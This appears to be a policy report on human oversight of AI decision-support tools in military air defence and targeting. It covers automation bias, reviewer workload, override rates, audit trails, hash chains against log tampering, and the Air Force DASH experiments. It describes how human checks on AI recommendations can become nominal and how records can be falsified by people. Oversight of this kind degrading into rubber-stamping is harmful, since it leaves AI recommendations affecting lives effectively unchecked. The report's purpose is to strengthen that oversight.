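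Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who asked the laboratory to investigate, complained of an "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He also described the crews' day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Few people could stay vigilant through that, however well they understood the software. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the shootdowns partly to flaws in how the military buys and develops software.

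### Rejecting good advice

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian one.

The 2026 West Point study treats this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) more cautiously say that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The crew needed more trust in the system if they read the display and disbelieved it, but a clearer display or fewer simultaneous tasks if they never took it in. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship the year before.

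Navy training also encouraged sailors to doubt the equipment. A 1991 manual warned that the system for querying an aircraft's identity might be faulty. If time was short and no correct reply came, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". In the running example, a crew following that rule would treat an aircraft with a broken transponder as hostile.

The West Point study gives no reliable estimate of how often future officers reject good AI advice. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are probably far too high. Participants were counted as rejecting the advice if they did not switch answers, and the count seems to include people who had already answered correctly before the AI agreed with them. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about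 524 trials with AI advice, and the study reports 516. Excluding the trials in which the AI agreed would have roughly halved that number. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

The earlier survey suggests that skilled people are more likely to stick to their own answers. People who got every practice round right changed their answers on AI advice in 18% of cases, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This tendency helps skilled people when they are better informed than the tool, but hurts when the tool has information they lack.

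Whether to guard more against wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a recommendation depends on the decision. Wrongly rejecting is usually worse for a launch, but wrongly accepting is far worse when the recommendation is to open fire on an aircraft that may be an airliner.

### Counting reviewers and errors

An air force can estimate beforehand whether it has enough people to check a tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool nominates 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the daily number Sankar used when defending AI in targeting. A single reviewer would get a new target every 86 seconds.

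Assuming a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets a day takes 333 person-hours, which is 14 people working around the clock. If each person can review for six hours a day, the air force needs 56 reviewers, or 112 if two people have to review every target separately. With only 14 reviewers, it would have 84 hours of reviewing time a day, or about five minutes per target.

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of them let 12 through. Reviewers who catch only 20%, because they are tired or have five minutes instead of 20, let 24 through. The tool is the same, but twice as many errors get past the review. To get back to 12 at the lower catch rate, engineers would have to halve the tool's errors from 30 to 15.

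Reviewers also reject good recommendations. If they reject 5% of the 970 correct ones, about 49 legitimate targets are dropped or sent back for more work. A commander who sees only those 49 will conclude that the review is a nuisance, because the 18 errors it stopped go unnoticed.

### What the override rate hides

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. It is easy to collect, but a low rate does not prove that the tool is good or that the reviewer is careless, though people tend to read it as one or the other. Three hypothetical units, each with 1,000 recommendations and nine overrides, show why.

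| Unit | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive reviewers | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Poorer tool, inattentive reviewers | 30 | 6 | 3 | 0.9% | 24 |
| Poorer tool, misplaced distrust | 30 | 0 | 9 | 0.9% | 30 |

A high rate is just as ambiguous, since it can come from a bad tool or from reviewers who dislike a good one. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers knew what each picture showed, so they could classify every answer as right or wrong use of advice. A unit at war often never learns which recommendations were wrong. It may learn that a target it struck was a school, but it is much less likely to learn that a target it rejected was genuine.

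Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, pointed to the same gap in September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times. She doubted whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said that in many cases that person lacks the time, information or ability to challenge it.

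Her testimony offered an argument without measurements, but all three units in the table support it, since each could produce 991 recorded approvals. Another witness, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without that verification, nobody can fill in the table's second column for a real unit.

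### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), people worked alone or in pairs on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The cadets' results are consistent with this but do not prove it. General expertise is less dependable than such training. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports tests in which experts often struggled to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them, and in which AI help made people slightly better in some situations and much worse in others. The article promotes its writers' own test method, but its advice to expose people to bad output as well as good is sensible for any course.

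A second reviewer helped less in the laboratory than simple calculation suggests. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, both miss 16%, so about five of the 30 errors get through instead of 12. However, if either can reject a recommendation, the share of good ones they wrongly reject rises from 5% to almost 10%. In the flight experiment, pairs were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong directives and to miss what the automation did not flag. Two people at one screen see the same faulty information, and each may assume that the other has checked it.

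The second person therefore needs different information, or at least should not see the first one's answer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would similarly require a commander or operator to verify a target with a secondary source. For the battle manager, calling air traffic control is a better check than having a colleague look at the same screen.

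Planted errors are recommendations that supervisors know are wrong and mix in with the real ones. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Planting errors makes them more common, which should help reviewers notice them. In laboratory experiments on supervisory control, an automation failure also affected people's behaviour more than a run of good results did. There is less evidence that the effect lasts in daily work, and none of these experiments involved target review.

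The method also provides cases with known answers, which the override rate lacks. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also caught 18 real errors, there were probably about 30 real errors in total, and about 12 got through. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and because it assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

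Planted errors are safe enough in target planning, where software can withdraw the false case as soon as the reviewer has answered. They are a bad idea on a live air defence screen, because somebody might send fighters after an aircraft that does not exist. The battle manager should instead be shown them in replays of past shifts.

Limits on pace have the least direct evidence, but a slower pace leaves more time to check each recommendation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress set a "temporal minimum", which would make fully autonomous engagement an exception tailored to the mission. A minimum time does not guarantee a check, since a bored reviewer can wait it out, but it does remove the most common excuse for not checking, which is lack of time.

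A limit on the number of recommendations is easier to enforce than a limit on review time. Five reviewers who each need 20 minutes per recommendation can handle 15 an hour, so the tool should release no more than 15 an hour, starting with the most urgent, and hold the rest. During a missile attack, recommendations cannot be held, so those threats need narrow automatic rules that a commander has approved beforehand. For planned strikes on buildings, the delay is usually tolerable, and a commander who finds it too long can assign more reviewers.

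## Recording a decision so that it can be reconstructed

If the software records only an approval and its time, the record cannot show whether the reviewer studied the evidence for a minute or just waited for the minute to pass. The Pentagon's "traceable" principle does not specify what else the software should record. A practical test is whether an investigator who was not in the room could work out from the record what the tool received, what it did with that input, and what the battle manager could have known when she approved the launch.

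### What the audit trail must hold

The log needs to include every report as it arrived, with its provenance, including the reports the tool discarded. A filter may have removed the one radar return that showed a second aircraft, and an investigator cannot discover that from the reports the tool kept.

The same reports can lead to a different recommendation after a software update, so the log has to record the version of the tool, any model inside it, the settings and the full text of any prompt. A version number is not enough if an engineer can change the merging threshold without changing the number. The unit may also build some of the software's functions itself, and somebody has to keep the old versions of those too. Maven, for example, includes a tool for building functions on top of language models without writing code, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*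 from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The record should contain every option the tool produced, including those it dropped, and the reasons it dropped them. Otherwise an investigator sees only the chosen option and cannot tell whether a better plan was dropped because of a wrong fuel figure.

The record should distinguish what the screen showed from what the system held. The sources behind a score may have been one click away, so the record should show whether the battle manager opened them. It should also show what she did and when, the post she held, and the order that gave her the authority.

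An officer's reason for a decision is the hardest item to record honestly. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude, working inside Maven, drafted legal justifications for strikes. If an officer accepts such a draft with one click, someone who later reads the file may take it for her own reasoning. The log should record who or what wrote each reason, and whether it was written before or after the action.

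### A sample record

This record continues the invented case. The tool still merges reports on direction alone.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Number 37; all times in UTC |
| Input 1 | Ground radar, 14:02:00: one object, 170 km from the boundary, 9,000 m, 830 km/h, no transponder reply; lies in direction 075° from the coastal receiver |
| Input 2 | Coastal receiver, 14:02:20: military type of radar, direction 074°, no distance; radar library dated 3 February |
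| Input 3 | Data link message from neighbouring centre, received 14:03:20: "probable military aircraft"; original source and time of observation not stated |
| Discarded | 212 weak radar returns, stored separately |
| Not consulted | Civil flight plans; no connection |
| Clock error | Radar, data link and console under 0.01 s; receiver under 0.5 s; neighbouring centre unknown |
| Software | Tool version 4.2.1, settings file 118; language model for the summary only, version and temperature stored |
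| Merging rule | Join reports if their directions differ by less than 2°; distance not required; supplier's default, no approval on file |
| Merge | 14:02:23: inputs 1 and 2 joined into one track |
| Starting chance and losses | 10% hostile; 10 points for staying on the ground if hostile, 1 for a needless launch; set by air defence staff |
| Score | 31% at 14:02:24; 64% at 14:03:21, with input 3 treated as independent |
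| Options | Send the alert pair: expected loss 0.36, recommended. Stay on the ground: 6.4. Divert two fighters returning from training: dropped, low fuel |
| Prompt | Full text stored, including two standing rules from user feedback |
| Screen at approval | One track, "possibly military, 64% hostile"; launch recommended; list of sources closed |
| Human actions | 14:02:35 acknowledged; 14:03:12 opened list of sources; 14:03:19 closed it; 14:03:40 assistant phoned air traffic control; 14:04:34 approved launch without changes |
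| Authority | Battle manager, day shift; may launch to identify, under the air defence commander's standing order 12 |
| Reason | Typed by her at 14:04:41: "Unidentified, inbound. Deadline 14:05. No answer yet from air traffic control." |
| Sent to crews | 14:04:36: "possibly military" |
| Fingerprints | Of record 36 and of this record |

An investigator can see, without interviewing anyone, that the merge was based on direction alone and that double counting was possible. The record also shows that the battle manager looked at the sources for seven seconds and closed the list one second before the neighbouring centre's message arrived. She never saw on her screen that its source was missing.

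The record preserves the separate reports. It can't show on its own whether there were two aircraft, but someone who later obtains the airliner's flight plan can use it to find out.

### Linking the pieces

A list of entries shows what happened but not what depended on what. A provenance graph records those links. The best-known standard for provenance graphs is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in twelve documents on 30 April 2013, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing data. The central document, *PROV-DM*, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a report or a track. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears responsibility for those entities and activities.

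In the example, the radar report and the receiver's report are entities. The merge is an activity that used both and generated a new entity, the single track. The tool is the agent associated with the merge. A second activity used the track to generate the recommendation, and a third, the approval, used the recommendation to generate the launch order. The battle manager is the agent for the approval and acted on behalf of the air defence commander. PROV has a relation for acting on someone's behalf, so it can record delegated authority.

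An investigator can follow these links backwards from the launch order to the receiver's report. If engineers later find that the receiver was faulty, they can follow the links forwards to every track and decision that relied on it. The graph also helps prevent double counting. If the neighbouring centre's message derives from the coastal receiver's report, both lines of evidence lead back to the same entity, which the software can count once.

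PROV supplies a vocabulary but leaves its users to decide what to record, so a PROV graph cannot show a link that nobody entered. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that, in the Minab case, an analyst had noted changes at the site in a tool that was not connected to the target database. A graph of the database entry could therefore have shown the age of its imagery, but not that the note existed.

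### Agreeing on the time

The recorded one-second gap between the list closing and the new message arriving is reliable only if the clocks agree. If the data link terminal's clock had been two seconds fast, the message would have actually arrived while the battle manager was still looking at the sources.

Computers correct their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server. Suppose a terminal sends a request at 10.00 seconds by its own clock. The server receives it at 12.05 by the server's clock and replies at 12.06, and the reply reaches the terminal at 10.11. The server appears to be 2.05 seconds ahead on the way out and 1.95 on the way back, so the terminal moves its clock forward by the average, 2.00 seconds. The method assumes that both trips took equally long, which may be false on a congested military link.

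Many time servers get their time from navigation satellites, whose signals an opponent can jam. A clock that loses the signal keeps running but drifts. Each log entry should therefore include an estimate of the clock's error and a serial number that shows the order of entries from the same machine. Each report should also have two timestamps, one for when the observation was made and one for when the report arrived.

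### Hash chains

Someone with access to a log may want to change it after an accident. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses a hash function, which calculates a short fingerprint from a record of any length. Each new record includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so its own fingerprint depends on every earlier record.

In a toy version, the system computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 10, adding the number in the new record, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first record holds the receiver's direction (74), the second holds the score (64), and the third holds the time of approval (154 seconds after first contact). Somebody then changes the score to 31 to hide the double counting.

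| Record | Original calculation | Fingerprint | After the change | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, 74 | 0 + 74 | 74 | 0 + 74 | 74 |
| Score, 64, changed to 31 | 740 + 64 = 804 | 28 | 740 + 31 = 771 | 92 |
| Approval, 154 | 280 + 154 = 434 | 46 | 920 + 154 = 1,074 | 7 |

The third record still contains the old fingerprint, 28, but the changed second record now gives 92. Anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the mismatch. A forger who controls the whole log can also rewrite the third record, so that the chain is consistent again and ends in 7. The system therefore sends its latest fingerprint every minute or so to somebody outside the unit. A headquarters that received the original final fingerprint, 46, can prove that the log has changed. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut records off the end, which the chain alone would not.

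The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could easily find another record with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used real function, has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the receiver measured 94° and its software wrote 74°, or an officer typed that she had checked the flight plans when she had not, the chain preserves the false entry. It also cannot show events that nobody logged. Only a separate record can expose a false entry. The telephone exchange's own log of the call to air traffic control is worth keeping for this reason, since it comes from a different machine and a different person looks after it.

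### Replaying and explaining

To replay a decision, an investigator feeds the recorded inputs into the recorded version of the software and checks whether it produces the same output. A match suggests that the record is complete. If the outputs differ, something important is missing from the record, often the order in which reports arrived.

Replaying the example would produce one track every time but would not show why. To find the cause, the investigator reruns the software with one thing changed. If she changes the merging rule to require a distance in both reports, the software produces two tracks, which shows that the original rule caused the merge. Rerunning the software cannot show why the air force accepted that rule, but she can use the settings history to find out whom to ask.

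Investigators can rerun a tool with a piece of evidence removed even if nobody understands the software's inner workings. This is useful because ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check each other, and an AI planner replaces them with something close to a black box, as Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. However, a single changed run may mislead. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the Lantos Commission that small changes in the input of statistical systems can produce substantially different outputs, according to Military Times. Fifty slightly different runs show whether the removed evidence mattered or whether other small changes would also have altered the output.

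Investigators cannot rerun the battle manager's decision. They can show another officer the same screens to test whether the display would mislead people in general. But that officer knows she is taking part in an inquiry, and her choice does not reveal what the battle manager was thinking.

Language models add a further difficulty because they may answer the same prompt differently each time. One cause is the temperature setting, which adds randomness. Answers can vary even with the randomness switched off, because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its additions. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, while adding 4 and 4 first and then 1,000 gives 1,010. A busy server groups requests in ways that change this order, and a tiny difference in the result can change which word the model produces. In 2025,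 the US company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. When it changed the software to keep the order of the calculations constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

The log therefore has to store the answer the battle manager saw. Reruns can still show how typical that answer was. If 97 of 100 repeat "possibly military", she saw the model's usual answer, but if only 55 do, the model was almost as likely to give a different one.

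A rerun also requires the model version that produced the original output. An investigator looking into a Maven assessment from early 2026 may need a version of Claude that the Pentagon no longer has permission to use. An air force can archive an open-weight model itself. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 240 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. If only the supplier holds the model, the air force has to agree on later access in the contract.

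### Prompts, broken links and secret sources

Users can change a tool without noticing. The Brazilian assistant turns any comment left with a thumbs-down into a standing rule and adds up to 15 of these rules to later prompts. Dantas and colleagues give a harmless example: a reviewer asked for numbered lists, and the assistant soon began using them. A comment such as "stop warning me about civil traffic" could take effect in the same way, and the next shift would get different answers from a tool that appeared unchanged. The record must contain the assembled prompt, with the author and date of each rule, and someone should approve rules that affect more than layout.

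When communications fail, each station has to keep its own chain. After the link returns, a joining entry can include the latest fingerprint from both chains, so that any later change to the earlier entries can be detected. The stations should not replace their original logs with a merged timeline. If air traffic control's answer reached the centre at 14:04 but a broken link kept it from the battle manager until 14:09, a merged timeline would make it look as though she had ignored it.

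When a source is secret, the record must be split. The receiver's full report might stay on a top-secret network, while the battle manager's log holds a releasable summary and the fingerprint of the original. A cleared investigator can then confirm that the original has not changed. However, the fingerprint can reveal the contents of a report that has few possible values. If the report gives only a direction in whole degrees, anyone could compute all 360 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the report before fingerprinting it, and keeping that number with the secret original, prevents this.

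Allies may refuse to disclose the sources of their reports. According to CSIS, Maven has a portal that handles requests to share intelligence with partner networks and sends out releasable products. Each product should keep a link to its original. For the neighbouring centre's message, an arbitrary observation number would be enough. If the message and the receiver's report both carried number 7316, the tool could match them to the same source without anyone revealing the type of sensor.

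Storage is a problem mainly for video. A record like number 37 takes up perhaps 20 kilobytes, so 1,000 a day add up to about 7 gigabytes a year. Filming ten consoles continuously at two megabits a second each produces 79 terabytes a year. Logging which items were on the screen and having software redraw it takes less storage.

How long to keep records is harder to decide, because allegations may surface late. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a US helicopter attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019 that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home. Maven's image recognition had detected their vehicle, but the public learned this only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Logs kept for six months, or even five years, would have been deleted by then. A sensible rule is to keep the small text records for decades and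 the bulky sensor data for months, with an automatic hold on deletion whenever a weapon is fired or somebody reports harm. Deleting the sensor data doesn't break a hash chain as long as the data's hash is kept.

### What civil rules require

Airliners have recorded their flights for decades. In the US, the data recorder on a modern airliner must automatically store at least 88 kinds of measurement and keep the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder keeps only two hours on many aircraft, which has proved too short. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, investigators lost the voice recording because nobody stopped the device before it overwrote itself. An air defence console that saves only the last few hours could likewise overwrite the record of an interception before the unit learned, the next day, that the aircraft was an airliner.

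The logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act is less specific. It covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. That list covers provenance and human checks, but the only input data it requires is the data that led to a match. An equivalent rule for the battle manager's tool would leave out the discarded radar returns.

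Two draft standards are meant to add detail. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft, prEN 18229-1, separates changes inside an AI system, such as sensor values and performance, from changes outside it, such as its users and surroundings. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, provides a common information model for logged events. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text had reached its final draft and the European text had reached public enquiry. The listing for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the international standard, gives a publication date of June 2027.

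IEEE 7001, a published standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels from 0 to 5 for different audiences, including accident investigators. A buyer can specify the level a supplier must reach. An air force could write any of these rules into a contract. The flight recorder is the best model of the four because its measurements are fixed in advance, so neither the crew nor the manufacturer can choose what to save.

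### Delay, secrecy and blame

The software fills in almost all of the sample record automatically, but the battle manager has to supply her reason. Typing reasons for 1,000 recommendations a day, at 20 seconds each, would take more than five and a half hours of staff time. She could instead tap one of a few standard reasons or say her reason aloud for the console to record. Some designs ask for a reason only when the user rejects a recommendation. This saves time but makes accepting easier than rejecting, which is especially risky when the reviewer is tired. Accepting and rejecting should therefore take the same effort.

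The objection about secrecy is stronger. A complete log shows an enemy what the sensors can detect, what confidence threshold the tool must meet and what the rules of engagement allow. Restricting access by role helps, as does keeping a second log of who reads the first. A forward post can also encrypt its entries so that only headquarters can decrypt them, which makes the file unreadable to anyone who captures the console. Keeping no log would not protect an air force's secrets, and would remove its means of finding out who has looked at them.

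Operators have good reason to fear that a log will be used mainly to blame them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Defense Department official, describing who is responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool, named the human operator first. A log of approvals alone would support that view, because it would name only the battle manager. The sample record also shows that nobody approved the merging rule and that air defence staff set the loss figures. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a bill, has a provision on "accountable individuals" for each weapon system that uses AI to recommend targets or courses of action. Logging their decisions too would spread the scrutiny more fairly.

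Civil aviation goes further by separating safety investigations, whose sole purpose is to prevent accidents, from proceedings about blame. A military force can do the same for near misses, but it cannot promise officers this protection after an unlawful attack. An officer who knows this may write a careful phrase instead of her actual reason, and no log design can fully prevent that.

### What is known about systems in use

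There is little public evidence about logging in military systems, and most of it comes from suppliers and leaks. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for its target management software, describes a list of the changes made to each target, required approvals for sensitive targets, and access by role and classification. According to the brochure, the software also captures decisions for later evaluation. The brochure does not mention model versions, prompts or what a user's screen showed. It is a three-year-old sales document, so the software in use may record more than the brochure describes, or less.

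The clearest evidence of a gap concerns the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a platform that connects soldiers, sensors and commanders. In September 2025, an internal Army memo warned about the prototype that "we cannot see what users are doing". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that any authorised user could reach all the data and that the system did not log users' actions. Anduril, the lead contractor, called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Collins (2025) reports that the Army said it had dealt with the risks. By August 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications, and soldiers were using it in staged combat in California, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The developers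 had a working battlefield system before they had a log, although early prototypes often lack features and the memo was about security rather than inquiries into decisions.

The U.S. Army has specified such logs for business systems. Its *Business System Application Layer Audit Log Policy* (2025) covers actions by people and by software, and links each one to a specific identity. The Army's rules may therefore track business transactions more closely than recommendations to launch fighters.

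Much less is public about Maven. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the offices that have run it as "largely tight-lipped", and the number of US strikes it has aided is classified, according to Shabibi. A witness from Amnesty International told the Lantos Commission that the Pentagon doesn't have to state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to an incident. Maven may well keep excellent logs, but outsiders cannot check whether it does, or whether investigators have ever used such logs to reconstruct a strike.

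Procurement rules do little to close the gap. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took a hypothetical AI programme through the planning steps that the Pentagon prescribes for software. They found that direction on tracing models and governing training data was weak or absent, and that much of the relevant guidance was scattered across supplementary documents. A programme office can therefore follow the main instruction and still buy a tool that cannot produce a record like number 37. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to tools that recommend or "materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If enacted, this could apply the directive's requirement for auditable technology to target-planning tools, though it might still exclude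 a tool that recommends only a launch to identify an aircraft.

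## Testing the operator and the tool together

Records such as number 37 help after something has gone wrong. To find out beforehand whether battle managers make better decisions with the tool, an air force has to test them with it, because measuring the tool's accuracy alone is not enough.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose the tool gives the right recommendation in 90 of 100 cases, and a battle manager working alone would get 80 right. Her score with the tool depends on how many of the 10 wrong recommendations she corrects and how many of the 90 right ones she wrongly overrides.

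| Tool alone | Wrong ones she corrects | Right ones she spoils | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 right | 0 of 10 | 0 | 90 right |
| 90 right | 6 of 10 | 2 | 94 right |
| 90 right | 2 of 10 | 9 | 83 right |
| 85 right, with obvious mistakes | 12 of 15 | 1 | 96 right |

The less accurate tool gives the better result here because the operator can recognise its mistakes. A buyer who tested only the software would choose the more accurate tool.

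The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a human to improve on its results. If a tool is right 97 times in 100, an officer who wrongly rejects 5% of its good recommendations adds almost five errors and can remove at most three, so the combined accuracy falls even if she catches every mistake the tool makes. But this calculation treats all errors as equal. Her checks are still worthwhile if rejecting a good plan wastes two minutes and accepting a bad one means losing an aircraft.

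In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments covered many kinds of task, so we can't use them to predict how a battle manager would do with an AI tool, but they are a good reason to test the two together.

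A test has to compare the human alone, the tool alone and the human with the tool, on cases of similar difficulty. Both solo results are needed to tell whether the tool helps the human and whether the human improves on the tool. The Brazilian pilot study by Dantas and colleagues has so far covered only the human alone and the tool alone.

### The DASH experiments of 2025

The US Air Force's main trials of this kind are the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams spend two weeks in Las Vegas writing a tool for one type of decision while battle managers try it out and comment. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 types of decision, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

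In DASH 1, in April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers used new software to work out which actions towards an object were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing it. Four companies and a military coding team wrote the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, reports that the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as the humans made. Practice may explain part of the gain in speed, because the run with software came second.

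In DASH 2 in July, six companies and a military team wrote software to choose the best weapon system for a target. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The tools ranked the options, so nobody had to read all 300. That makes how often the top option was sound the important figure, and the Air Force's accounts don't give it.

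They do say that accuracy was on par with human performance, and that one correction to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The plan to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather also came from DASH 2. Maj. Gen. Claude, who described it, said that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that two weeks was not enough time to build in all the checks. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle, which makes them harder for a hurried officer to catch.

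Even the reported gain in speed varies by source. Claude said the software took about eight seconds to generate ten plans and the humans about 16 minutes to generate three. That makes the software 120 times faster per set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan, the figure Breaking Defense used. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment's lead team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. He may have been measuring a different part of the process, and a commander can't tell from these figures how much time a crew would save.

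DASH 3 followed in September, with operators from the US, Canada and the UK. The tools now had to produce whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft to another base or protecting a drifting ship. DVIDS, the US military's media service, quotes Ohlund as saying that AI systems generated options in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

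*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) gives both the 6,000 solutions and the 97% figure without specifying which experiment produced the 97%. A reader could conclude that 97% of the 6,000 solutions were viable, which nobody has claimed.

### MASH, May 2026

The next experiment, a Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint called MASH, connected the three types of tool. One identified possible actions against a target, another matched weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and the third built a full course of action around the match. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the three tools in each simulation came from different teams, and an Air Force Research Laboratory program passed data between them.

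Connecting tools can compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 73% of cases. A later tool might catch an earlier mistake or build on it, as the battle manager's tool does when it recommends a launch based on a wrongly merged track. Only a test of the whole chain can show which happens more often.

The Air Force has not published a viability rate for MASH. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing and that initial trends showed significantly faster decisions. The most specific result comes from one participant, Capt. Adam Sochia, who said his team completed five or six taskings with the tool in the time one had taken a week earlier. His team had also had a week's practice by then.

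| Experiment | Task | Published result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and allowed | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions; similar error rate | Human with tool against human alone for speed; tool against human for solutions and errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Two tools with over 6,000 solutions each to about 20 problems in an hour; accuracy similar to humans' | Mostly tool against human |
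| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under a minute and 97% viable for the best system; about 19 minutes and 48% for humans | Best tool against typical humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One captain's estimate of five or six taskings in the time of one | Human with tool against human alone, a week apart |

### How strong the 97% is

The DASH 3 result compares the best of several systems with typical humans. A fairer comparison would set the best system against the best crew, or a typical system against a typical crew. The public accounts don't give the other systems' scores.

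The highest score in a comparison also tends to overstate the winner's quality, even if every score is honest. If seven equally good systems each produced viable plans 90% of the time and each faced 30 problems, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would get 29 or 30 right, a score of 97% or better. Luck may not explain the real result, since the winning company may have prepared its data more thoroughly than the others. A second test of the same system on new problems would be an easy way to find out.

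The number of trials matters as well, and the Air Force's accounts of DASH 3 don't state it. If the best system produced 97 viable plans in 100 trials, its true rate could plausibly be from about 92% to 99% (the 95% confidence interval). A system with a true rate of 92% would still produce 97 or more viable plans in about one of every 27 such tests.

| Viable plans | Observed rate | Plausible true rate |
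|---|---|---|
| 28 of 29 | 97% | 83% to 99% |
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 92% to 99% |
| 970 of 1,000 | 97% | 96% to 98% |

These ranges assume that each plan is a separate trial. Counting 300 plans for one problem as separate successes or failures would be misleading, because a tool that overlooks the clouds in that problem may produce 300 bad plans. For 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, the effective sample is therefore much closer to 20 than to 6,000. Nineteen successes on 20 problems would be consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 76% to 99%.

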